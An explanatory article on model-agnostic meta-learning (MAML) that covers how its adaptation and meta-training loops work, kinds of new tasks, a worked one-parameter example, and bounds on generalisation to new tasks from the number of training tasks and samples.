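# How well initialisations learned by MAML generalise to new tasks, and what the number of training tasks guarantees

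## How MAML learns an initialisation

Meta-learning methods train a model on many separate learning problems so that it can learn a new one from little data. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), one of the best known, searches for an initialisation, a set of starting parameters from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to fit a new problem. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It is called model-agnostic because it works with any model that gradient descent can train, whether for classification, regression or reinforcement learning. More recently, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, applied it to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and to LSTMs, an older recurrent type.

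An initialisation is useful only to the extent that it works on tasks that were not used to learn it. Its performance on these new tasks depends partly on the number of training tasks and the amount of data in each.

### A few-shot example and its vocabulary

The usual example is image classification from a handful of labelled pictures. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced a dataset for this, miniImageNet, which has 60,000 small colour images, 600 in each of 100 classes. Each learning problem uses five classes. The model receives one labelled image of each class (a "5-way 1-shot" problem) or, in an easier version, five of each ("5-way 5-shot"), and must then label other images from the same classes. Five images are far too few to train a deep network from random parameters, so any success must come from what the model learned from earlier problems. Finn and colleagues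 used 64 of the classes for training, 12 for validation and 24 for the final test, so the test problems contain only classes that were not used in training.

A task is one learning problem with its own data distribution, here telling five particular classes apart. The task environment is the probability distribution that tasks come from, here the random choice of five classes. The idea of an environment goes back to *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which gives handwriting as an example. Telling "A" from all other characters is one task, telling "B" from all others is another, and a program that has learnt to undo small rotations has an advantage on every such task. Within a task, the support set is the data for adapting the model, and the query set is separate data for scoring the adapted model.

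The amount of data is described by the number of training tasks, m, the number of samples available for each training task, n, and the number of samples used to adapt to a task, K. In miniImageNet, a five-class task has 3,000 images to draw on, so n is 3,000, while K is 5 in the one-shot version and 25 in the five-shot version. (Papers on few-shot classification usually count K per class, which gives 1 and 5.) It is harder to determine m, because the 64 training classes allow more than 7.6 million choices of five, but those tasks share classes and images and so are far from independent. Notation varies between authors. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, use m for tasks and n for samples, and Baxter does the reverse.

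### Adaptation and meta-training

MAML consists of two nested loops. Let w be the initialisation, the vector of shared parameters from which adaptation to every task starts, and let L(w; D) be the average loss of a model with parameters w on a dataset D. The inner loop, or adaptation, takes a task i with support set Sᵢ and performs a step of gradient descent:

wᵢ′ = w − α∇L(w; Sᵢ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step size α sets how far the parameters move in the opposite direction. The simplest case uses one step, but the method also allows several.

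The adapted parameters wᵢ′ then receive a score on the query set Qᵢ, namely the loss L(wᵢ′; Qᵢ). Fresh data matter at this point because a network can fit five support images perfectly and still mislabel the sixth. The outer loop, or meta-training, looks for the w that makes this score low on average over the training tasks:

minimise over w:  F(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ L(w − α∇L(w; Sᵢ); Qᵢ)

MAML evaluates the loss at the adapted parameters but updates the initialisation w. A good w can classify poorly before adaptation, as long as one gradient step on each task produces parameters that perform well on that task.

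To improve w by gradient descent, the outer loop needs the derivative of the query loss with respect to w, and w enters that loss through the adaptation step. The chain rule gives the meta-gradient for task i:

gᵢ = (I − α∇²L(w; Sᵢ)) ∇L(wᵢ′; Qᵢ)

The right-hand factor is the ordinary gradient of the query loss at the adapted parameters. The left-hand factor describes how the adapted parameters shift when the initialisation shifts. Here I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how strongly the loss curves in each direction. In a direction where the support loss has curvature h, the left-hand factor multiplies the query gradient by 1 − αh. If αh is close to 1 and the loss is bowl-shaped, a single step lands near the bottom from any starting point, so the initialisation hardly matters in that direction and the meta-gradient nearly vanishes.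 Where the support loss is flat, adaptation barely moves the parameters, and the query gradient applies to w almost unchanged. Meta-training therefore makes the changes to the initialisation that a few gradient steps on K samples cannot make.

In each round of meta-training, MAML draws a batch of tasks, adapts to each from the same w, computes the meta-gradients on the query sets, and moves w against their average by a second step size β. In the version that Fallah and colleagues analyse, each training task has 2n samples, with support sets of size K drawn from one half and query samples from the other. Training can reuse the same data for thousands of rounds. After training, MAML adapts to a new task by taking the same adaptation step on K labelled samples, starting from the final w, which is all that carries over from the training tasks.

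Ordinary pre-training also produces starting parameters, but it minimises the loss before adaptation, whereas MAML minimises the loss after it. Achieving the first aim need not help with the second, as *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) shows with sine waves. Each task is to predict a wave a·sin(x + b) from a few of its points, with the amplitude a and the phase b chosen at random. Because every phase is equally likely, the waves average to zero at each x, so a single network that minimises the average loss over all tasks outputs zero. Many settings of the parameters produce that output, and they all have the same average loss. MAML also finds a network that outputs roughly zero before adaptation, but its internal features allow it to produce the right wave after training on the sampled points.

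The same distinction also appears in language modelling. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) let models of up to 3 billion parameters keep training on the text they are reading, so that gradient steps store the text in the weights. Each training sequence serves as a task, and each stretch of text is used first as query data and then, once scored, as support data. The outer loop differentiates through the updates, as in MAML. In a toy model without attention, the mechanism transformers normally use to access earlier text, test-time updates helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When the starting weights were meta-learned, the toy model performed almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

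### First-order MAML and Reptile

The Hessian factor makes MAML computationally demanding. The update requires only the product of the Hessian with a vector, not the whole matrix, but computing that product takes an extra backward pass through the network. With several adaptation steps, the update contains a product of such factors, one for each step. First-order MAML replaces them all with the identity, so the outer loop updates w directly with the query gradient at the adapted parameters. Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, trains on one task for several steps to reach parameters w̃, then moves the initialisation a fraction ε of the way there, w ← w + ε(w̃ − w). It does not need to split the task's data into support and query sets.

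Reptile with a single inner step is ordinary training on the average loss, which fails on the sine waves. To explain why first-order MAML and Reptile with several inner steps work, Nichol and colleagues expand the expected updates for small step sizes. With two batches of data from the same task, the updates of MAML and both shortcuts contain two terms. One lowers the average loss before adaptation. The other increases the inner product between the gradients of the two batches. When that product is positive, a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other, so this term promotes generalisation between samples of the same task. Its weight relative to the first term is 2α in MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile, and it grows with the number of inner steps in all three. The expansion holds only while the step size times the number of steps stays small. It describes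 generalisation within a task and has no term for the difference between training tasks and new ones.

Finn and colleagues offer another reason why dropping the second derivatives may do little harm. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are locally almost linear, so many of the second derivatives may be near zero. *Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE MRI via Meta-Learning* (2026) still keeps the second-order terms, because tracing the thin wall of a heart chamber from K labelled scans demands precise boundaries.

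### The same procedure in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program) chooses actions in an environment and receives rewards. Each task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. Tasks in one task environment usually share their states and actions and differ in rewards or dynamics. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game in which the track's slipperiness varies between tasks. The model is a policy, a function from states to probabilities of actions, and the loss is the negative expected total reward.

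In reinforcement learning, the data are trajectories, the sequences of states, actions and rewards from single episodes. For each training task, MAML runs the policy with parameters w for K trajectories, uses them to estimate the gradient of the expected reward, and takes a gradient step to wᵢ′. It then runs the adapted policy for new trajectories, which serve as the query set, and uses them to update w. Both loops use policy-gradient methods, which estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, because the expected reward can't be differentiated directly when the dynamics are unknown. Each further adaptation step needs fresh trajectories from the current policy. In Finn and colleagues' simplest reinforcement learning experiment, a point moves in the plane towards a goal whose position differs from task to task. The policy's input contains the point's position but not the goal's, so only the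 rewards provide information about where the goal is.

A meta-policy is a reinforcement-learning policy trained to adapt quickly to new tasks. In MAML, it is the policy whose parameters are the initialisation w. Unlike an initialisation for image classification, it produces its own support set, so changing w changes both the starting point of the update and the data used to compute it. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cooking robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the pots may be in a closed cabinet. If the initial policy never opens the cabinets, its trajectories contain no information about the pots, and no gradient step can extract any.

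An agent can also adapt without gradient steps. In RL², which Beck and colleagues describe beside MAML, the policy is a recurrent network whose weights stay fixed on a new task. Its hidden state records past states, actions and rewards, persists from one episode to the next, and changes the agent's behaviour. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that adapt by taking the history of the task as additional input. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) distinguishes gradient-based adaptation, which replaces the weights w by w − α∇L and acts on the current observation, from in-context adaptation, which leaves w unchanged and acts on the observation together with a context C. Beck and colleagues think MAML has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, because a policy-gradient step is a general learning rule that can, under certain conditions,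 make progress on any task, while a learnt memory may fail outside the tasks it was trained on. This argument concerns what the learning rule can achieve in principle and does not establish how good the policy is after one or two steps.

### Why a low loss on the training tasks is not enough

The query sets are training data for the initialisation, even though the adaptation step does not use them. The outer loop repeatedly adjusts w to lower the loss on the query sets of the m training tasks. A low F(w) therefore shows only that adaptation works on the tasks and samples used to select w.

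With a single training task, the outer loop can set w to a solution of that task, so that the loss is low with hardly any adaptation. Adaptation to a second task then starts from the solution to a different problem. Baxter points out that, in general, whatever a learner extracts from one task is likely to be specific to it. More tasks make this shortcut harder, but a large network may still find parameters that suit each of several hundred training tasks for reasons specific to those tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz call this meta-overfitting, where fine-tuning succeeds on the training tasks but the success does not transfer to other tasks from the same distribution.

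Increasing the number of samples per task, n, gives a more accurate picture of the m training tasks, but does not show how well they represent the environment they were drawn from. The transfer risk is the expected loss after adaptation on a newly drawn task, and the meta-generalisation gap is its excess over the loss after adaptation on the training tasks. Meta-training directly reduces the training loss, but not the gap. Estimating the gap requires tasks not used in meta-training, such as those from the 24 test classes of miniImageNet. Even these tasks represent only the environment they came from. For example, a robot trained in simulated kitchens may be used in a kind of kitchen that the simulator could not produce.

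## Three kinds of new task, and an example that can be solved exactly

A program that reads handwriting can treat each writer as a task. After meta-training on m writers, it may have to read new pages by one of them, which is a recurring task: a training task with fresh samples. It may also have to read a writer from the same population who contributed no training data, which is a new task from the same task environment. Writers from a country where people form their letters differently are shifted tasks, because they come from a different task environment than the training tasks. An initialisation can do well on recurring tasks and badly on the other two kinds, so a claim that MAML "generalises" is unclear unless it specifies the kind of task.

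### Which kind a benchmark measures

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, use handwriting data to test the same-environment case. They divide the writers at random into 2,509 for training, 538 for validation and 538 for testing, so the training and test writers come from one population.

They argue that miniImageNet, by contrast, measures performance on shifted tasks. Its training tasks use only 64 of the 100 classes, and its test tasks use none of those 64. If both sets of tasks were random draws of five classes from all 100, a single task would stay within the 64 training classes about one time in ten, and ten tasks in a row would do so about once in nine billion. Nor do the tasks look like random draws from a much larger pool of classes, because thousands of training tasks would then involve thousands of classes, not 64. Splitting the classes at random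 therefore does not split the tasks at random. Other researchers count test classes from the same dataset as the same environment, and the shift is certainly milder than a move from photographs to X-rays. But much of the theory assumes that training and test tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, which is not true of miniImageNet.

The distinction affects how methods compare. On miniImageNet with five images per class, first-order MAML reached 76.0% accuracy in Setlur and colleagues' comparison, less than two points behind the best of four methods. They also built a same-environment test from photographs of shoes. Each task is to recognise one shopper's taste, defined by a pair of attributes. With 1,000 training tasks, first-order MAML reached 80.1% on this test and the best method reached 86.6%. With only 50, first-order MAML fell to 69.9%.

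Part of that fall occurs because, when an environment contains a limited number of tasks, drawing more training tasks makes it more likely that a test task has already been seen. This environment has so few attribute pairs that the 1,000 training tasks missed only 16 of the pairs in the test. Most of the "new" tasks were therefore recurring ones with new photographs, whereas far fewer were after 50 training tasks.

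### Transfer risk, the gap and the training error

Let Aᵢ(w) be the expected loss on task i after adaptation from the initialisation w, averaged over fresh support sets of K samples and fresh query samples. Three averages of this quantity correspond to the three kinds of task:

- Rₘ(w), the average of Aᵢ(w) over the m training tasks, is the expected loss on recurring tasks.
- R(w), the expectation of Aᵢ(w) over tasks drawn from the task environment, is the transfer risk.
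- R′(w) is the same expectation over a different task environment, from which the shifted tasks come.

Meta-training cannot compute any of them. It has only F(w), the loss after adaptation measured on the stored samples of the training tasks. The meta-generalisation gap is R(w) − F(w), and it has two parts:

R(w) − F(w) = [Rₘ(w) − F(w)] + [R(w) − Rₘ(w)]

The first bracket comes from the limited number of samples per task and the second from the limited number of tasks. For an initialisation fixed in advance, both brackets are zero on average, because the training tasks are fair draws and the query samples are separate from the support samples. The gap appears because the outer loop selects the w that suits the training tasks and samples. For shifted tasks, the gap also includes the difference R′(w) − R(w). *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) defines the gap for this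 case and gives the example of a health application trained on one population of users and deployed in another.

A small gap does not make an initialisation good, since a useless w can have the same high loss on old and new tasks. The test error, or excess loss, compares w with the best possible initialisation instead. For recurring tasks, Fallah and colleagues split the expected test error of a learned w into three terms:

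Rₘ(w) − min Rₘ = [Rₘ(w) − F(w)] + [F(w) − min F] + [min F − min Rₘ]

The first term is the generalisation error. The second is the training error, which measures how far the outer loop stopped from the minimum of its objective. More rounds of meta-training reduce it without any new data. The third term is zero or negative on average, because the minimum of a measured loss tends to lie below the minimum of the true one. An upper bound on the sum of the generalisation and training errors therefore also bounds the test error on average.

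### A model with one parameter

All these quantities can be calculated exactly in a model small enough to solve by hand. The calculation below does not come from a paper, but Jose and Simeone (2020) work through a closely related one in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*.

Each task is to predict numbers that scatter around an unknown centre. Task i has centre cᵢ, drawn from an environment with mean c₀ and variance τ². Its samples z equal cᵢ plus independent noise of variance σ². The model is a single number w with loss ½(w − z)², whose gradient is w − z. One adaptation step of size α on a support set with mean s therefore gives

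w′ = w − α(w − s) = (1 − α)w + αs

The adapted parameter is a weighted average of the initialisation and the new data, and α is the weight of the data.

For meta-training, each of the m tasks has n support samples with mean sᵢ and n query samples with mean qᵢ. Setting the derivative of F to zero requires (1 − α)w + αsᵢ − qᵢ to average zero over the tasks, so the minimiser is

ŵ = (1/m) Σᵢ (qᵢ − αsᵢ)/(1 − α)

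Training gives the same ŵ whether it adapts on all n support samples or averages over all subsets of size K, because the subset means average to the mean of all n samples. First-order MAML also gives ŵ, because the factor it drops is here the constant 1 − α.

qᵢ and sᵢ each equal cᵢ plus an error of variance σ²/n. The weights on the training centres sum to (1 − α)/(1 − α) = 1, so ŵ equals their mean c̄ plus an error of variance σ²(1 + α²)/(mn(1 − α)²).

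The expected loss after adaptation on a task with centre c is

½(1 − α)²(w − c)² + ½σ²(1 + α²/K)

The last part is noise that no initialisation can remove. Averaging the first part over each kind of task gives the expected excess loss of ŵ:

- On recurring tasks the best initialisation is c̄, and ŵ misses it only through sampling noise. The excess is σ²(1 + α²)/(2mn).
- On new tasks from the same environment the best initialisation is c₀. The mean of m centres differs from c₀ with variance τ²/m, which adds (1 − α)²τ²/(2m).
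- If the environment's mean moves by δ, the best initialisation moves with it, which adds (1 − α)²δ²/2.

Fallah and colleagues prove the same 1/mn rate on recurring tasks for a wider class of convex losses. With τ = σ = δ = 1, α = ½ and m = n = 10, the three terms are 0.00625, 0.0125 and 0.125. Even the largest is small compared with the loss that remains at the best initialisation, which for K = 1 is 0.625 from noise plus 0.125 from the spread of the tasks, (1 − α)²τ²/2. Papers differ on whether the loss from task spread counts as excess. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020) subtracts only the noise, so its excess risk is positive even for the best initialisation.

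The meta-generalisation gap of ŵ is 0.0375, exactly twice its excess transfer risk of 0.01875. Half of the gap arises because ŵ does worse than c₀ on new tasks, and the other half because ŵ fits the training data better than c₀. Similarly, the generalisation error on recurring tasks is 0.0125, and the negative third term in Fallah and colleagues' split cancels half of it. The training error is zero because ŵ is the exact minimiser. If the outer loop starts one unit away from ŵ, the training error is initially 0.125, and ten rounds on the full data with step size β = 1 reduce it to about 0.0004.

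Jose and Simeone use samples that are 0 or 1 and a loss without the factor ½. Their formula for the gap agrees with this one except in the coefficient of the task variance, which they print as 1 + α², while the calculation gives (1 − α)². The printed coefficient would be right if a task's support and query samples had unrelated centres, but they share one centre, so most of its variation cancels in qᵢ − αsᵢ. At α = ½ the printed coefficient is five times too large.

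Keeping the support and query sets separate also avoids a bias in this example. If training used the same n samples both to adapt and to score, the measured loss would be too low by a further ασ²/n, because the adapted parameter would already have moved towards the samples used to score it. With n = 10 and α = ½, this bias is 0.05, which is larger than the whole gap of 0.0375, and adding more tasks does not reduce it.

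### Ten times the tasks or ten times the samples

With ten times as much training data, the excess loss depends on where the data go.

| Training data | Recurring tasks | Added on new tasks | Added by the shift | Total on shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10, n = 10 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.125 | 0.14375 |
| m = 100, n = 10 | 0.000625 | 0.00125 | 0.125 | 0.126875 |
| m = 10, n = 100 | 0.000625 | 0.0125 | 0.125 | 0.138125 |

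Adding tasks reduces both of the first two terms tenfold. Adding samples per task reduces only the sampling noise, and even with unlimited samples, the 0.0125 term from having seen only ten tasks remains. For recurring tasks, adding tasks and adding samples help equally, so an experiment on recurring tasks can't be used to find out how many tasks an environment requires. Neither change affects the shift term.

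An initialisation learned from m tasks of the shifted environment, with ten samples each for support and query, has an excess of 0.1875/m there. Two such tasks give 0.094, which is lower than any number of tasks from the old environment can achieve. The advantage over old tasks depends on how large the shift is compared with the spread of the tasks. A shift of δ increases the excess as much as having only τ²/δ² training tasks would. That is one task in this example but 100 tasks for δ = 0.1, in which case the old data are well worth using.

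Jose and colleagues simulated a similar problem, estimating the probability of a 1 from a series of 0s and 1s. This probability averaged about 0.17 across tasks in the source environment and 0.44 in the target environment. As the numbers of tasks and samples grew together, the gap between the training loss and the loss on target tasks levelled off above zero, even though about half of the training tasks came from the target environment. When they varied how much the source and target tasks counted in the training loss, giving some weight to both generally worked best.

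### The best step size before and after a shift

The step size has so far been fixed at ½. For an initialisation at c₀, the transfer risk is ½[(1 − α)²τ² + α²σ²/K + σ²]. A larger α removes more of the distance between the initialisation and the task's centre but carries more noise from the K samples into the adapted parameter. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

α = τ²/(τ² + σ²/K)

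With τ = σ = 1, this step size is ½ for K = 1 and 5/6 for K = 5. The step should be small when the tasks are very similar and large when there is plenty of adaptation data. If the centres and the noise are normally distributed, a step of this size gives exactly the Bayesian estimate of the task's centre, with the task environment as the prior. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (Goyal, Rongali and colleagues, 2026) extends this correspondence to other convex losses and priors. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't always reach the Bayesian optimum in those cases, even with the best settings, so the paper's method adds noise to the steps and averages the predictions from the last few.

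After a shift of the mean by δ, the average squared distance from the initialisation to a task's centre is τ² + δ², and the best step size becomes (τ² + δ²)/(τ² + δ² + σ²/K), which is always larger than before the shift. Tuning on the training tasks can't detect this increase, because their average squared distance from the initialisation is still τ². With K = 1 and δ = 1, the best step size rises from ½ to 2/3, and keeping the old one raises the loss by only 0.04. With δ = 3, it rises to 10/11, and the loss is 1.88 at the old step size and 0.95 at the new one. If instead the mean stays the same and the tasks become more alike, the tuned step size is too large.

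In this model, taking t steps of size α on the same support set has the same effect as taking one larger step of size 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. Two steps of size ½ equal one of size ¾, and ten discard the initialisation almost entirely. Turan, Tax and Loog (2022), in *When MAML Learns Quickly, Does It Generalize Well?*, found a similar pattern in simulated linear regression with one input, ten adaptation samples and an initialisation near the mean of the tasks. Over environments with small task variance, the average squared error was 1.21 after one step, 1.19 after two and 1.76 after ten, of which noise accounts for 1. With larger task variance, a few steps were not enough, and ridge regression, which penalises large parameters and used no other tasks, was the safer choice whenever there were at least as many samples as inputs.

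### What the example leaves out

MAML seems unnecessary in the one-parameter model, because ordinary training on all the samples estimates c₀ more accurately. At α = ½, MAML's ŵ is the average of 2qᵢ − sᵢ, which subtracts the support data and amplifies the noise. The plain average of all 2n samples per task lowers the recurring-task term from 0.00625 to 0.000625, as much as ten times the data would. MAML returns this same average if its training step size is −1, the best value in this model, while the step at test time stays positive. Bernacchia (2021), in *Meta-learning with negative learning rates*, proved that the best training step is negative in linear regression with more parameters than query samples. With fewer parameters than query samples, he showed that a slightly negative step is at least as good as none. The training step stops mattering when the number of tasks is unlimited.

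This equivalence with ordinary training depends on every task having the same curvature. *When Does Adaptation Win?* (2026), a study of quantum control, relies on the same condition to derive that MAML's solution coincides with the average-task solution, and that the loss there before adaptation grows in proportion to the task variance. When curvatures differ, the two methods can reach different solutions. Suppose that half the tasks have their minimum at 0 with curvature 1.8, half have it at 1 with curvature 0.2, and α = ½. Ignoring noise, ordinary training weights each task by its curvature h and settles at 0.1. MAML weights each task by h(1 − αh)² and settles at 0.9, close to the minimum of the flat tasks, because a single gradient step goes most of the way to the minimum of the steep tasks from any starting point.

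Whether more tasks help also depends on the number of parameters. With one parameter, additional tasks always help on average. In Bernacchia's regressions with more parameters than query samples, the training data do not fully determine w, so the result also depends on where the outer loop started. More tasks can then raise the test loss, because fitting them also means fitting their noise and individual differences.

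Neural networks differ even more from the example. Their losses are non-convex, so the outer loop may stop at any of many initialisations with similar training losses but different transfer risks, whereas the example has only one ŵ. A network also learns a representation, the internal features that determine what a gradient step can change. Such features gave MAML its advantage on the sine waves, but the one-parameter model has none to learn. The example's three terms therefore show how errors from samples, tasks and shift add up around a single best starting point, but not how much a good representation helps or how many tasks are needed to learn one.

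## Guarantees for new tasks from the same task environment

Unlike the one-parameter example, neural networks have no exact formula for their error, so guarantees for them are upper bounds on the meta-generalisation gap that hold for any task environment. Some bounds depend on how many solutions the learner can choose from, and others on how strongly any single training task affects its choice.

### Baxter's model

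Baxter assumes that the m training tasks are drawn independently from one task environment, with n independent examples of each. A hypothesis is one fully specified model, such as a network with fixed weights, and a hypothesis space is a set of hypotheses. In ordinary learning, a person chooses the space in advance, for example by deciding which image features a classifier may use. In Baxter's model, the learner has a family of hypothesis spaces, chooses one, and then looks within it for a hypothesis for each task. MAML's closest counterpart to a hypothesis space is an initialisation together with all the models that adaptation can reach from it.

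The learner scores a space by its average loss on the training tasks when each task uses the best hypothesis in the space. The aim is a space whose best hypothesis also has a low true loss on new tasks, on average over the environment. For losses between 0 and 1, Baxter proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the second average exceeds the first by at most ε for every space in the family, provided that

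m ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C₁/δ)

n ≥ (256/(mε²)) ln(8C₂/δ) and n ≥ 64/ε²

The capacity C₁ is roughly the number of spaces in the family that differ noticeably in performance, and the capacity C₂ is the same count for sets of m hypotheses, one per task, from a shared space. Because the guarantee covers every space at once, it holds however the learner searches. The constants are so large that even if C₁ is 1, so that there is nothing to choose, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require about 130,000 tasks with at least 6,400 examples each. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the requirements grow than for planning an experiment.

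If no space in the family suits the environment, the learner gets a poor space and an accurate estimate of how poor it is. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) therefore describes the choice of family as still requiring guesswork, although a much weaker guess may be enough. A person needs to assume only that some small set of useful features exists, without specifying them.

The guarantee also concerns an average over tasks, so the learner may still do badly on individual tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound how often this happens. If the training loss plus ε is 0.05, at most a quarter of new tasks have a best achievable loss of 0.2 or more. Finding the best hypothesis in the chosen space takes further data from the new task, and the amount needed is proportional to the logarithm of the space's capacity. Without the training tasks, the learner would have to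 search the whole family, which usually has a much larger capacity.

### Examples per task: the a + b/m form

Baxter applies the theorem to a network whose first layers compute k features for all tasks, using W shared weights. Each task adds its own output layer with k + 1 weights. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the requirements become

m of order W/ε², and n of order (k + 1 + W/m)/ε²

The second has the form a + b/m, where a is the number of examples needed to learn a task when the features are known and b is the number needed to learn the features. Counting weights gives the same form. Together, m tasks have m(k + 1) + W weights to fit and mn examples, so each task needs about k + 1 + W/m examples.

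With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, the number of examples required per task is proportional to 10,011 for a single task, 111 for 100 tasks and 12 for 10,000 tasks. The reduction is smaller if most of the weights are task-specific, and there is none if no weights are shared. Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form for features that take only the values 0 and 1.

New tasks have the same requirement on n as recurring tasks, but they also have a requirement on the number of tasks m, which grows with the number of shared weights. In this example, m must be about 2.3 million at ε = 0.1, even without the constants. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), a short paper written in the 1990s, describes this bound as very large and states that fewer tasks should be enough in practice.

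An experiment in the same paper supports that expectation. The tasks were 14 functions of ten bits, each depending only on how many bits were 1. After training on one function with 131 examples, the network solved that function perfectly, but its features did not separate inputs with two, three and four ones. With 13 training tasks of 31 examples each, the features separated all the groups. However, 13 random draws from 14 functions include about nine different ones on average, so this environment was small enough for the training tasks to cover much of it.

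Recent capacity bounds also grow with the size of the model. Goyal and colleagues tune the regulariser and step size of their noisy gradient method on a set of training tasks. For h tunable settings and d model parameters, their capacity measure is of order dh, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of training tasks their bound requires grows with this measure.

### From stability to a gap of order 1/√m

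*Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning* (Maurer, 2005) examines how the learner responds to changes in its data instead of counting the possible solutions. A meta-learner has uniform stability β′ if removing one training task never changes the measured loss after adaptation by more than β′, whatever the task. The bound follows in three steps, shown here for separate support and query sets.

Let Zᵢ be the data of training task i, ℓ(w; Zᵢ) the query loss after adaptation from w, and M the largest possible loss. Let ŵ be the learned initialisation and G its meta-generalisation gap, R(ŵ) − F(ŵ).

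1. *The average gap.* Replace training task i with a newly drawn task, and let ŵᵢ be the initialisation learned from the altered set. Task i is now as new to ŵᵢ as the drawn task was to ŵ. All the tasks are independent draws from one environment, so the expected loss is the same in both cases. The expected gap therefore equals the average of ℓ(ŵᵢ; Zᵢ) − ℓ(ŵ; Zᵢ) over the training tasks. A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so this difference is at most 2β′.

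2. *The influence of one task.* Replacing task i changes R(ŵ) by at most 2β′, and the loss on every other training task by at most 2β′. The loss on task i itself can change by as much as M, but it has a weight of only 1/m in F. In total, G changes by at most 4β′ + M/m.

3. *From the average to a single training run.* McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity that depends on m independent inputs, none of which can change it by more than c. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a quantity exceeds its mean by at most c√(m ln(1/δ)/2). Inserting c = 4β′ + M/m gives

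G ≤ 2β′ + (4mβ′ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

If β′ is of order 1/m, the product mβ′ stays constant and the bound shrinks as 1/√m. With M = 1, β′ = 1/m and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.63 for 100 tasks and 0.061 for 10,000.

The proof makes four assumptions. The training tasks must be independent, or the first and third steps fail. The new task must come from the same environment, or it cannot be swapped with a training task in the first step. The loss must be bounded. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, has no upper limit, so the theorem covers it only when it is capped. The meta-learner must be stable, with β′ falling faster than 1/√m.

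Maurer verifies the last premise for a form of regularised least squares regression, not for neural networks. Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning*, extend the argument to MAML and Reptile, using a theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer on the stability of stochastic gradient descent. When there are many tasks, most outer-loop updates do not involve the deleted one, and shrinking step sizes limit how far the two runs can drift apart. The loss after adaptation must change by at most L′ times any movement of w, and its gradient must change by at most γ′ times that movement. If step t of the outer loop has size at most c′/t, then after T′ steps

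G ≤ O(L′² T′ √(ln(1/δ)/m))

If meta-training makes a fixed number of passes over the tasks, the number of outer steps, T′, grows in proportion to m. The more exact version of the bound then shrinks only if γ′c′ is less than 1. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained MAML with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, at a learning rate of 0.005, so the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments.

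Some other bounds use a finer notion of stability that also takes into account the number of samples within a task. Others are based on how much the solution depends on the data. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (Farid and Majumdar, 2021) combines this latter approach with stability.

### Why separate query sets remove a term

Maurer's original theorem covers learners that measure an adapted model's loss on the same examples used to adapt it. This measured loss is too low even on a new task, so the gap has a second part, the expected true loss on a new task minus the expected measured loss. Maurer shows that this second part is at most 2β, where β, the stability of adaptation, is the most that deleting one example from a task can change the adapted model's loss. For gradient descent on n examples, β is of order 1/n.

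When the query set is separate, the adapted model does not depend on it. For any fixed initialisation and a newly drawn task, the expected query loss then equals the expected true loss, and the second part is exactly zero. This leaves MAML with the bound of order 1/√m. For Reptile, which does not hold out a query set, the bound is

G ≤ O(L′² T′ √(ln(1/δ)/m) + L² T/n)

where T is the number of adaptation steps and L limits how fast the ordinary loss changes with the parameters. More tasks reduce only the first term. The bias from reused samples in the one-parameter example behaves in the same way.

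The bound applies only approximately to Reptile. Al-Shedivat and colleagues derive it for a learner that minimises the loss on reused data, and argue that Reptile comes close to this when it takes few, small adaptation steps. They also cite an experiment by Nichol and colleagues in which first-order MAML did worse on handwritten characters as the overlap between support and query data increased.

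Chen, Wu and colleagues derived the same 1/√m bound for support/query training in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020). They compared support/query training with leave-one-out training, which adapts to all but one of a task's samples, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for every sample. Each test uses unseen data, but the model has adapted to one sample fewer than it will have on a new task, so the bound again depends on the stability of adaptation. For prototypical networks, which classify an image by its distance to the average features of each class, the leave-one-out bound is of order 1/√m + 1/n.

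### Why the number of samples still matters

Chen and colleagues warn that the gap may depend on n even if an upper bound on it does not. The proof treats each task and its samples as a single random draw. Small samples still add noise, but the M/m allowed for replacing a task is large enough to cover it for any n.

The one-parameter example shows the difference. With unit variances, α = ½, m training tasks, and n samples in each support and query set, the expected gap is (0.25 + 1.25/n)/m. The gap shrinks to zero as m grows, whatever the value of n, but at a fixed m it is smaller when n is larger. At m = 10, it is 0.15 with one sample per set, 0.0375 with ten, and 0.025 with unlimited samples.

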